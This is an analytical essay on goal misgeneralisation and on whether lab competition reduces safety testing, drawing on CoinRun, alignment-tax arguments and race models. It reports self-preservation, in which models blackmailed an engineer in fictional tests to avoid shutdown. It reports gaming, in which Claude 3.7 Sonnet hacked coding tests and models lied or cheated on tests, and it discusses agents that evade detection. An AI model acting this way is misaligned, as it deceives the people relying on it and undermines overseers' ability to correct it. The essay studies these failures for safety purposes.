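# Would competition push AI labs to skip the work of making learned goals generalise safely?

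## Learned goals that fail outside training, and what the question asks

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a machine learning system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its developers intended, even though they rewarded it correctly in training. Most research on it concerns reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and a training algorithm adjusts it towards those that score well. The failure appears under distribution shift, when the situations a system meets in use differ from those it trained on. Developers can make it rarer through goal-generalisation work, which here means varying the training data, searching for failures, retraining and testing again. This work takes time and money, and the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are competing to release them. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect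 that competition to make labs skip the work.

### A wrong goal, a wrong reward and plain incompetence

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that one too, still steering skilfully around obstacles but repeatedly collecting penalties, even though it could observe its own past rewards.

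When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was incompetence, because the agent's skills failed to carry over. It is the milder of the two failures, because an agent that stands still or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this world, while one that skilfully follows a bad guide runs up a large negative total.

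A badly specified reward is a different problem, in which developers reward the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two problems by how well the system scores on its reward function. A system with a misspecified reward scores well while doing something its designers never wanted, whereas a system with a misgeneralised goal scores badly because it is pursuing something else. Changing the reward could not have fixed the sphere-visiting agent, because its reward was already correct.

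Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. Call the reward used in training $R$, and the reward that the agent's behaviour in the new environment seems to maximise $R'$. "Seems to maximise" needs a criterion, so they compare two explanations of an observed path $\tau$. One explanation treats the path as the product of a goal-directed agent and averages over the goals it might have:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

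where $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of each goal. The other, $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$, averages in the same way over "devices", policies that follow some fixed rule with no goal behind it. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average. In a grid world small enough to compute both sums, a path leading to the goal's old location came out as an agent's with probability 0.9999, and the path of a policy that had merely memorised its route came out at 0.07.

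Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculations are intractable for large systems. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a cruder check. It measures whether a failing agent still performs well where the intended goal and the suspected substitute agree, and whether it still achieves the substitute goal where they differ. If it does both, incompetence is a poor explanation for the failure.

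Shah and colleagues use a broader definition. It covers any learning system, but it also requires the system to be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would be enough for the system to achieve it. The definition can therefore be applied to language models, though it can be hard to establish that their reward was correct. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, answered a question about stealing from a grocery store with detailed tips. Perhaps its training contained few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

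### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments designed to produce the failure. The simplest uses CoinRun, a platform video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the level. A program generates the levels, so memorising one route is no use. In every training level the researchers placed the coin at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When they then put the coin in random accessible places, the agent generally ran straight past it to the right-hand end.

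To test whether the agent was heading for the end wall rather than just running right, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. But the critic, the part of the training algorithm that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The agent's policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the same correct reward, despite being trained on it together. The coin may still have had some effect on the agent's behaviour, since the agent missed it slightly less often than a policy that ignored coins would have.

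The training score could not have revealed any of this. In every training level the coin is at the right-hand end, so a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and a reward of 10 for reaching the end give the same score on every run, whatever the agent does. The algorithm adjusts the agent only through that score, which is no higher for pursuing the coin than for pursuing the end. Training on more levels of the same kind would not separate the two goals, and neither would testing on new levels of that kind, which is the usual way to check a trained system.

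When the intended goal and a substitute work equally well in training, inductive bias determines which one the agent learns. Inductive bias is the tendency of a given network and training method to find some solutions more easily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes often, because a substitute can rest on simpler features than the intended goal or be achieved more often along the way to it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general point as a lemma: if a training environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the different one elsewhere. The lemma doesn't give a probability, and the early experiments are little help in estimating one because, as Shah and colleagues admit, researchers built many of them to fail.

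An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal doesn't perfectly match the intended one in training. In another of Shah and colleagues' test worlds, an agent gains a point for each apple, loses one for each collision with a monster, and can pick up shields for protection. Shields earn no points, so the training data contained the information needed to tell "collect shields" from the intended goal. But the training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. Given 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. The tendency to collect shields had lowered its training reward too little for the algorithm to remove it.

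*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a test similar to CoinRun for language models, in which the models assign crews to trading runs. One copy of a model first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that shares out work fairly, and another trained on documents about dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. On new cases where the two rules conflicted, the charter-trained copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the other copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose the documents that determined which rule each copy followed, and they used a fictional setting and mostly a single training run per condition. In ordinary development, no one deliberately sets what decides such conflicts, and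 developers may not know what it is.

### What the work consists of

Language models today go through several kinds of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, list predicting text, imitating example answers, RL from human ratings, and RL on tasks with checkable answers. They trained maze-running agents through more than a hundred different sequences of one or two stages and found that preferences from the first stage persisted after a second stage with a different target. Swapping the order of the stages could change where the agent ended up. These are toy mazes, but if anything similar holds for language models, a lab cannot check a model's goals after one stage and assume that the result still holds after the next.

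Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that training on a curated set of tasks inevitably leaves some distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the world. They also built a small model so that RL on questions under one label raised its accuracy there from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on the same questions under another label fell from 40% to zero. The result shows that a model's training score can rise while its performance collapses elsewhere, but not how often this happens, because they built the model to do it.

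Anthropic has published a detailed account of what a lab does about such failures. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, start from tests that placed AI models in fictional dilemmas, where models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. With one step added from Shah and colleagues, the work runs roughly like this:

1. Search for failures. Testers construct situations unlike the training data, in which the intended conduct and some plausible substitute call for different actions. In the blackmail test Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to a shorter companion post, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.
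2. Find the cause, by training variants of the model and comparing them. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the safety training itself had encouraged the behaviour, whether other training had spilled over, or whether the safety training had failed to cover such situations. They settled mainly on the gap in coverage: nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat, and the tests had the model acting on its own with software tools.
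3. Change the training. Imitating about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined similar temptations only cut misconduct from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which it also reasoned about its values cut the rate to about 3%. Conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice worked as well, despite looking much less like the test.
4. Test on situations kept out of training. Training on near-copies of the blackmail test improved the score on that test without reducing misbehaviour on broader held-out measures. A lab that looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the problem solved.
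5. Apply the change to a full-scale training run, and watch for unexpected effects as well as the expected ones.
6. Monitor the model after release, and return to the search when something new turns up.

Whether the blackmail counts as goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense is debatable. Kutasov and colleagues think that the model, in a situation its safety training didn't cover, fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI. It kept its skills but didn't behave as intended, which fits the broader definition well enough, but nobody has identified a single substitute goal behind the blackmail.

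The procedure worked on the behaviour it targeted, as Anthropic reports no blackmail on this evaluation from any Claude model since Haiku 4.5. It is less dependable as a general method. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports that the effect of training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI faded as tests became less like the training material, and disappeared in tests where the model acted as an agent. Baines and colleagues trained a model on documents setting out seven rules and then showed it examples of five. The model followed the other two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for a model that had never seen the documents.

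Nobody can list in advance every kind of variety that will matter. Some features of the world stay fixed throughout any training period, and Shah and colleagues give the absence of a pandemic or a major war as examples. The loop from search to retest therefore has no natural end. A lab has to decide when it has done enough, and rivals could influence that decision.

### What doing more of it costs

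"Alignment tax" is the usual name for the disadvantages of an aligned system (one that does what its developers and users intend) compared with an unaligned one. Jan Leike, who was then at OpenAI and later co-authored the Anthropic study, divided the tax into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (December 2022).

A performance tax is any loss of ability compared with the unaligned baseline, as when the unaligned model scores $Z$ on a task and the aligned one scores $Z' < Z$. Leike prefers to measure the tax by the extra computation the aligned model needs at inference to reach $Z$. If it has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The tax can also be negative, since alignment training sometimes improves a model.

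A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release.

Goal-generalisation work can incur all three taxes. Building tests and training variants is mostly a development tax. Each further round of testing and training adds delay if the release has to wait for it. A model that has learned caution too broadly may also refuse legitimate work, which customers will experience as worse performance. A lab in a hurry can have money to spare and still be unwilling to wait, so it might skip the work even if the work needs only a small budget.

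### The claim in its strong and weak forms

"Competition" here means rivalry among frontier labs for customers, investment and the earliest release. "Skip" is ambiguous. The strong claim is that a lab with rivals does almost no work on making a model's learned goals generalise safely before releasing it, while the weak claim is only that the lab does less of this work than it would on the same model without rivals.

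The strong and weak forms of the claim need different evidence. Looking at what labs do is enough to test the strong form, and Anthropic's work on Claude already makes it hard to defend as a claim about every lab, because Anthropic did that work in a crowded market. The same work doesn't test the weak form, because Anthropic might have done twice as much without competitors, or the same amount, or less.

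Evidence of neglect has the same limitation. Anthropic's assessment of Claude 4 during training found the blackmail problem, among others, and the improved safety training came with later models. A company without rivals might also have released the model first and fixed it later. Leike notes in his post that even without competition, a less capable model is worth less to customers, development costs discourage investment, and each day of delay loses revenue from people who would have paid for the unaligned version. We therefore can't assume that a lab without rivals would be perfectly careful, and $w_0$ could be quite small.

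Whether competition reduces the work is a separate question from whether $w_0$ would be enough, though the word "safely" makes the two easy to confuse. If $w_s$ is the amount of work needed for a model's goals to hold up acceptably in use, competition could reduce the work and still leave it above $w_s$, or it could make no difference while every lab falls short. Nobody currently knows $w_s$ for a frontier model.

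The weak form compares what AI labs do under competition with what a lab without rivals would do, but every frontier lab has rivals. Anyone who says that competition reduces or increases work on safe generalisation therefore has to estimate from other evidence how such a lab would behave.

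## The case that competition crowds the work out

People who expect rivalry to reduce goal-generalisation work argue mainly from incentives. They ask what another round of testing and retraining costs a lab, what the lab gets in return, and how rivals change the two. The full argument has five premises:

1. Much goal-generalisation work goes beyond what a model needs to pass the tests that decide whether it sells.
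2. The work costs time, computing power or performance.
3. The lab that does the work pays for all of it, while the harm it prevents would have fallen mostly on other people, or years later.
4. Buyers and investors cannot tell which labs have done it.
5. A lab that loses time loses customers, staff and capital to its rivals.

If all five are true, a careful lab pays for something that nobody rewards and falls behind the labs that don't pay.

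### The premises and the first objection to each

Customers mostly try a model on tasks like the ones it trained on, where a substitute goal may not show, as in CoinRun. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith relies on a similar point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He expects companies to deploy AI systems that seek power in ways their developers did not intend, because the systems will have proved useful in testing and developers will struggle to test everything that can come up after release. But he also points out that nobody will knowingly deploy a system whose misbehaviour makes it obviously useless, such as a house-cleaning robot that kills cats, so developers have to do part of the work to have a product they can sell.

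Of the three alignment taxes, delay is the one that rivals affect most directly. Scott Alexander argues in an essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) that AI safety affects the American race with China too little to matter. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* paraphrases his estimate of what safety regulation would add to training costs as 1–2% at most, but this estimate doesn't measure delay.

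Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people other than the one who made the decision. Carlsmith compares risky AI releases to carbon emissions, whose harm to society emitters barely take into account. A single release may add very little to the risk of a disaster, but the risk from many releases by many companies adds up. But companies do pay for some of the harm they cause. Carlsmith notes that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that people who expect AI to be safe, including President Trump, point to companies' civil or criminal liability for unsafe products.

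A model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations is close to what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. After a year without incident, a customer knows only how the model handled the situations that came up that year. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, say that customers struggle to evaluate AI safety and may put features and performance first. Independent evaluators could judge on the customers' behalf, but Mills describes a lack of trust in them, because some have close ties to the industry and the field shares a pool of funders. Patients can't judge the safety of drugs either, yet Grey and Segerie note that drug companies rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators, courts and insurers make carelessness expensive. They think AI still lacks those mechanisms.

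Lost time is expensive partly because the labs have so much money to earn back. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions, which they need steadily better models to justify. Their customers can also leave for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, sometimes more cheaply. Much therefore depends on staying competitive, but these figures don't measure how much the labs would lose from a few months' delay. AI Impacts, a research group, objects that even if many people are building AI very fast, doing so may not be in their own interest.

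### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a lab has a model ready but could delay its release by three months to search for failures and retrain it. Waiting would cut the chance of a $500 billion harm by 2 percentage points. The lab would bear $50 billion of that harm through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the rest. Waiting is therefore worth 0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion to the lab and 0.02 × $500 billion = $10 billion to society as a whole.

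Waiting costs the lab $0.5 billion if it has no rivals, because most of the sales are only delayed. Competition raises that cost to $3 billion, because some customers sign with another company and don't come back.

| | Value of waiting | Cost of waiting | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab without rivals | $1bn | $0.5bn | +$0.5bn |
| Lab with rivals | $1bn | $3bn | −$2bn |
| Society, if the lab has rivals | $10bn | $3bn | +$7bn |

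The lone lab waits and the racing lab doesn't, although waiting would be better for society in both cases. The last row counts the racing lab's entire loss as a loss to society, which is probably too much, since a rival gains a good part of that business. The example also leaves out what users lose by getting the model three months late, and the possibility that customers who leave move to a more dangerous model. Either could make waiting worth less to society.

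How much of the harm the lab bears matters a great deal. Write $H$ for the size of the harm, $\Delta p$ for the reduction in its probability, $s$ for the lab's share of it and $C$ for the cost of waiting. The lab waits if

$$s \cdot \Delta p \cdot H > C.$$

With these figures, the lone lab waits if its share is above 5%, and the racing lab waits if its share is above 30%. Competition changes the decision only between those two values, as it does at the example's 10%. Both labs would wait at a share of 40%. Neither would wait at 2%, where the externality alone would cause the neglect.

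The example also shows that the weak and strong forms of the claim need different premises. The weak form, that a lab does less of the work than it would without rivals, doesn't require the harm to fall on other people. If the lab bore the whole $500 billion, it would wait the three months even with rivals, but it would be less willing to wait a fourth or fifth month if rivals made each month more expensive. The weak form does require that the work has a cost, that rivals raise the cost of lost time, and that buyers don't reward the work enough to make up the difference. Some of the work must also go beyond what the product needs, or every lab would do all of it anyway.

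For the strong form to be true, nearly all the work would have to be useless for selling the product. The lab would also have to bear so little of the harm that even the first few weeks of searching, which presumably find the most, were not worth doing. Only the strong form requires the work to be this useless for sales, or requires any of the harm to fall on others.

### How a rival's date reaches the open-ended work

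The lab in the example compares two sums, but often a rival in effect chooses the release date by announcing or releasing its own model. Grey and Segerie say that companies under pressure to respond with their own releases often cut planned safety evaluations short.

When a release date moves up, open-ended work can lose the most time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab has planned twelve weeks of work before a release. Nine weeks are for tasks with a definite end, such as finishing the training run and getting the model to pass its product tests, and three are for searching for situations in which the model pursues the wrong goal. A rival's announcement then leads the lab to move the release up by two weeks. If the lab can't release a model that is half trained or fails its product tests, both weeks have to come out of the search, which shrinks by two-thirds even though the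 whole schedule shrinks by only a sixth.

A lab can easily shorten its search for failures because the search has no pass mark, so stopping after one week leaves nothing visibly unfinished. It is hard to argue for more time without being able to say what the search would find, especially when those who want to release can point to the date on which a rival will start taking customers. The failures that a longer search would have found may take months to appear, if they appear at all, and by then it can be hard to connect them to the shortened search.

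A lab may also put the work off, assuming that it can finish after release. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) quotes an internal email from Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, who called it an "absolutely fatal error in this moment" to worry about things that the company could fix later. This advice is often sensible for software but less so for a learned goal, because the first sign of the problem may be a competent system doing harm.

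Testers outside the labs also feel time pressure. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, describes burnout at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release. It attributes much of the strain to tight testing schedules and the conflict between developing quickly and leaving time for checks. This suggests that testing time is short, but it doesn't show what the testers missed.

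A lab could protect the search by setting a minimum for it before anyone knows the rival's date. This only helps if the lab keeps to that minimum once the date arrives.

### Customers, selection and the decision to deploy

Jan Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that alignment training could lose a company customers. If several companies have equally capable pretrained models, and one company's alignment training makes its model worse at some task, customers who care about that task have a reason to switch to a competitor's less aligned model. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, especially for models that customers use through an API, where switching is easy. He concludes that companies in a highly competitive market can't sustain significant alignment taxes unless someone enforces universal standards.

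Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with cautious restrictions, some of which hindered legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and attracted more users. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways too. Users could also see and resent DALL·E 2's restrictions, whereas they may never notice whether a lab has spent another month testing a model's goals. Such testing would put a lab at a disadvantage mainly by delaying its product. Leike also reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size, so at least some alignment work helps a lab compete.

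Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes a process that could operate even if no lab changed its practices. Natural selection occurs when individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions, because there will be many different systems, developers build on successful ones and imitate their rivals' successes, and users adopt some systems more than others. Traits that lead people to adopt a system will therefore become more common. A careful lab whose models arrive late would lose ground to less careful labs.

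Selection could also act on how the systems themselves behave. Hendrycks compares an agent under the rule "never break the law" with one under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has more options, so he expects it to do better in general. An agent can also win users by merely appearing useful. This part of his argument is closest to goal misgeneralisation, because the two agents may look identical in any test where the second would be caught.

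Hendrycks grants that some economic incentives favour safety, but he thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. His evidence is mostly historical. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Deep learning produced far more capable and versatile systems, and developers accepted them despite understanding them less well. This is decent evidence that developers will trade transparency for performance, but it does little to show that competition made them do it, since a lab without rivals would also have wanted methods that worked so much better.

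*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, applies the same reasoning to companies. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019, when it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals. Some of its safety-focused employees later left and formed Anthropic. Anthropic also came to accept that it had to sell products, and it now adds to the pressure on other companies. The *Overview* concludes that the good intentions of people at these companies "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". This conclusion seems too strong, given Anthropic's later work on Claude's safety training.

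In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith considers the decision whether to deploy a system now or to test it further, retrain it or scrap it. He argues that this decision depends on what the decision-makers believe about the system's alignment and what they stand to gain or lose if they are right or wrong. Competition makes deploying more attractive, because a company may want to keep up with a rival or deploy first. It can also leave the company less time to gather evidence about the system's alignment.

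He then describes a dynamic very close to the weak form of the claim. A developer that would have spent more time on alignment if its position were secure may accept more risk to gain or keep that position. Its competitors then have a reason to accept more risk too, which puts more pressure on the first developer, until each has to tolerate more risk or drop out of the race. Carlsmith presents this only as a possibility. He points out that drug companies also compete to be first without an obvious race to the bottom, and he warns against reading too much into abstract game theory. Economists have nonetheless built formal models of such races, and UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes one.

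In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but is writing for himself, considers what one cautious developer could do alone. It could "burn a lead", which means using its head start to work on safety, but the head start may be short when everyone is racing. It could also drop out and do safety research that helps everyone, but the developers still in the race would go on creating the risk.

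In the same essay, Carlsmith argues that the incentives to race may be weaker than people assume. Many treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes this view in order to reject it. In Carlsmith's example, two countries could race to build superintelligence, and the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. If it is going slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and a stronger position afterwards may not be worth that. It can therefore be stable for both countries to rush or for both to go slowly. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which players do best by cooperating as long as each expects the other to cooperate.

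But this works because extinction would kill the people making the decision too. A lab deciding whether to test for another month is often weighing smaller harms that would fall mainly on outsiders. If its rival waits, it can release first and take the rival's customers while other people bear most of the risk. The more of the harm falls on others, the closer the labs come to a prisoner's dilemma.

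Some people who have worked at the labs describe the pressure in stronger terms. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and left Anthropic before his stock options vested. Coxon wrote in September 2026 that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given talks to current employees of AI companies, told Mills that people there keep asking whether they should stop. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* relays an Axios report from November in which staff at both companies accuse management of prioritising winning the race over safety.

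These people know the companies well, but staff who resign in protest or talk to reporters are not a representative sample. None of their remarks describes a lab cutting short a particular search for failures because of a rival. The remarks are better evidence that employees feel the pressure than of how much work it displaces.

Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team, wrote in an open letter in December that Anthropic believes it must lead in capabilities because no other lab will take the right precautions, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026). He thinks this belief has accelerated the race and made cooperation harder. A lab that believes this will see delay as bad for safety as well as sales, because a less careful rival would be ahead in the meantime.

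## The case that competition rewards the work, or is not the obstacle

Some people who reject the crowding-out argument think that customers pay for aligned models, so labs compete on alignment much as they compete on price. On this view, competition gives labs a reason to do more work on making learned goals generalise safely. Others agree that labs do too little of this work, but think they would do too little even without rivals, in which case competition may hardly matter.

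### Why an agent that strays is a worse product

Labs increasingly sell language models as agents that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. If an agent starts pursuing the wrong goal halfway through, the customer pays for useless work that someone has to find and undo. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, tended to "hack" test cases when writing code, which means getting a program to pass its tests without making it work properly. This wastes the programmer's time and, if it goes unnoticed, may lead to the release of a broken program.

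An agent that sometimes goes astray is less likely to complete a longer task. Suppose it has a probability $q$ of going astray at each step, and one lapse ruins the task. It then completes $n$ steps with probability $(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is 1%, it finishes a 10-step task 90% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Cutting $q$ to 0.1% raises the success rate on the 100-step task to 90%. A lab that wants to sell long, unsupervised work therefore has a strong commercial reason to reduce $q$, even if its customers don't know whether a lapse came from a wrong goal or from incompetence.

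Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth buying. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owner would shut it down and its maker would have to redesign it. Organisations also try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones, so they should catch this kind of behaviour early. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped decide which self-driving car companies succeeded. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads on safety, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise fell behind, largely because a regulator took away its licence. Because the regulator intervened, the case doesn't show that customers would have punished Cruise on their own.

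An alignment windfall is an alignment measure that also makes the developer money or speeds up its work in the short run. The usual example is RL from human ratings. Jan Leike reports in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that people on average significantly preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3. The InstructGPT model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and GPT-3 had 175 billion. He adds that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may make a model less useful.

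*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that competition forces labs to adopt alignment techniques that improve their models, such as RL from human ratings. All the leading labs came to use it, probably because their models would otherwise have been worse products. The post also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that alignment training improved the abilities of large models, although models below about 10 billion parameters lost some ability.

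Readers of the post raised two good objections. One doubted that a lab would lose any capability by telling its raters to reward only helpfulness and ignore harmlessness. If that reader is right, a lab can use the profitable part of the technique without the rest. Another pointed out that even when alignment work improves the product, it still has a cost if spending the same money elsewhere would improve the product more.

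### Rinehart and Leike on the progress of 2025

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, goes further in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), claiming that the pressure to release new models has itself given labs powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an AI agent that holds realistic conversations with another model to try to draw out deception, sabotage and other misconduct. A separate model then scores the conversations, which gives developers a number to improve. Rinehart reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made significant progress in 2025, but he makes an exception for Elon Musk's lab, xAI.

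Rinehart bases his broader case on *Searching for Safety*, a book by Aaron Wildavsky, a pioneer of the study of risk. Wildavsky thought that people mostly don't know in advance which measures will make them safer and have to find out by trying. He distinguished anticipation (predicting and preventing harms) from resilience (building the capacity to absorb shocks and correct mistakes). He preferred resilience because each correction adds knowledge that makes the next one easier. On this view, labs learn how to make models safe by building, testing and repairing them, and a lab that stops because the next step might be dangerous gives up the knowledge it would need to manage the danger.

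Rinehart had already applied the book to AI in AEI's *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), where he criticised a vetoed Californian safety bill for assuming that a government committee could choose the right measures. He relied on Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice", the principle that a system stays stable as a whole only if its parts can take risks and sometimes fail. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough, gives a reason to think AI development meets this condition. He says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage.

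Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, provides much of the evidence for this optimism. In *Alignment is not solved*, a post subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", he recalls being nervous enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo, because labs were using far more RL and several of the resulting models lied, cheated on tests or blackmailed people in experiments. He now thinks the memo aged badly, because simple measures worked very well. Anthropic reduced misconduct in its agent tests to roughly zero with some example answers, some RL prompts and some synthetic data for the model that scores answers during training.

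If repairs take that little work, a lab in a hurry can still make them. But this doesn't establish Rinehart's stronger claim that competition produced them. Leike's account starts with a worried researcher and a memo, and he doesn't mention customers demanding a fix. xAI faced much the same market as the other labs, yet Rinehart doesn't count it among the labs that improved. This suggests differences between companies mattered at least as much as the pressure they shared.

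Both men qualify their optimism. Rinehart says there is no guarantee that misalignment will keep falling when capability rises by another order of magnitude, and cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a reason to wonder whether the search can keep up. Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. When they no longer can, developers will be trying to improve a score without being able to check what it measures.

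### Failures too rare for a customer to notice

The case for market rewards has to cover failures that appear only in unfamiliar situations if it is to refute the crowding-out argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent seriously misbehaves once in a million tasks. A customer who gives it 1,000 tasks a month can expect one such failure every 83 years, so that customer's own experience gives no reason to pay more for a model that fails once in ten million. But if the lab has 10,000 such customers, together they can expect ten failures a month.

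The lab is therefore much better placed than any customer to notice the problem, if it monitors how people use its model. Ten incidents a month could also reach the newspapers and embarrass the company into acting. But the calculation spreads the failures evenly over time, whereas distribution shift can cluster them. All copies of a model have learned the same goal, so a change in the world can make them all fail in the same week after years without trouble. This also weakens the appeal to Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice, since a model with millions of users is hardly a small part that can fail safely on its own.

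Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets can fail here. They describe races to the bottom on safety as extremely common in the history of industry, because companies could leave others to bear the harm and consumers struggled to judge safety. They contrast cars, where people can usually trace a crash to the vehicle and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do. An agent that deleted a company's records would resemble the car crash, but one that gave slightly skewed advice for years would be more like social media, and its developer would have much less to fear from customers.

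Even if customers don't understand rare failures, the work they pay for could also prevent them. The market argument depends on this happening reliably, and the evidence so far is mixed. Training Claude on advice conversations reduced its blackmail in tests that looked nothing like those conversations, but the effect of related training that OpenAI studied faded in less familiar situations.

According to Transformer, the AI professor Stuart Russell believes safe AI is possible, but says companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. He says they won't do so without regulation. His figure concerns human extinction, which is far more serious than most failures of learned goals, but the underlying problem is similar. Customers have good reason to pay for the first large reductions in the failure rate, but less and less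 reason to pay for later ones that they can't observe.

### What a lab without rivals would do

Leike observes that waiting costs money even without competition, which is the simplest reason to doubt that rivalry is the main obstacle. A monopolist would also want to start earning from a finished model, and it too would not bear most of the harm to outsiders.

The objection is easier to assess if it separates two sources of neglect. With $w_s$ again standing for the work a model needs, let $w_0$ be the amount a lab would do without rivals and $w_c$ the amount it does with them. The total shortfall is then

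$$w_s - w_c = (w_s - w_0) + (w_0 - w_c).$$

A lab may neglect some of the work of making learned goals generalise safely even without rivals, and competition may add to that neglect. Suppose a model needed twelve months of this work, and a lab would do four months without rivals but only three with them. Competition would account for one of the nine missing months, so removing the rivals would help very little.

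Leike's point gives a reason to expect the first bracket to be positive, but it has no bearing on the second. People who think competition crowds out the work can fully accept his point and still hold that rivals make matters worse, especially for the open-ended search for rare failures. To answer them, a critic would need to show that a monopolist would have stopped searching just as early.

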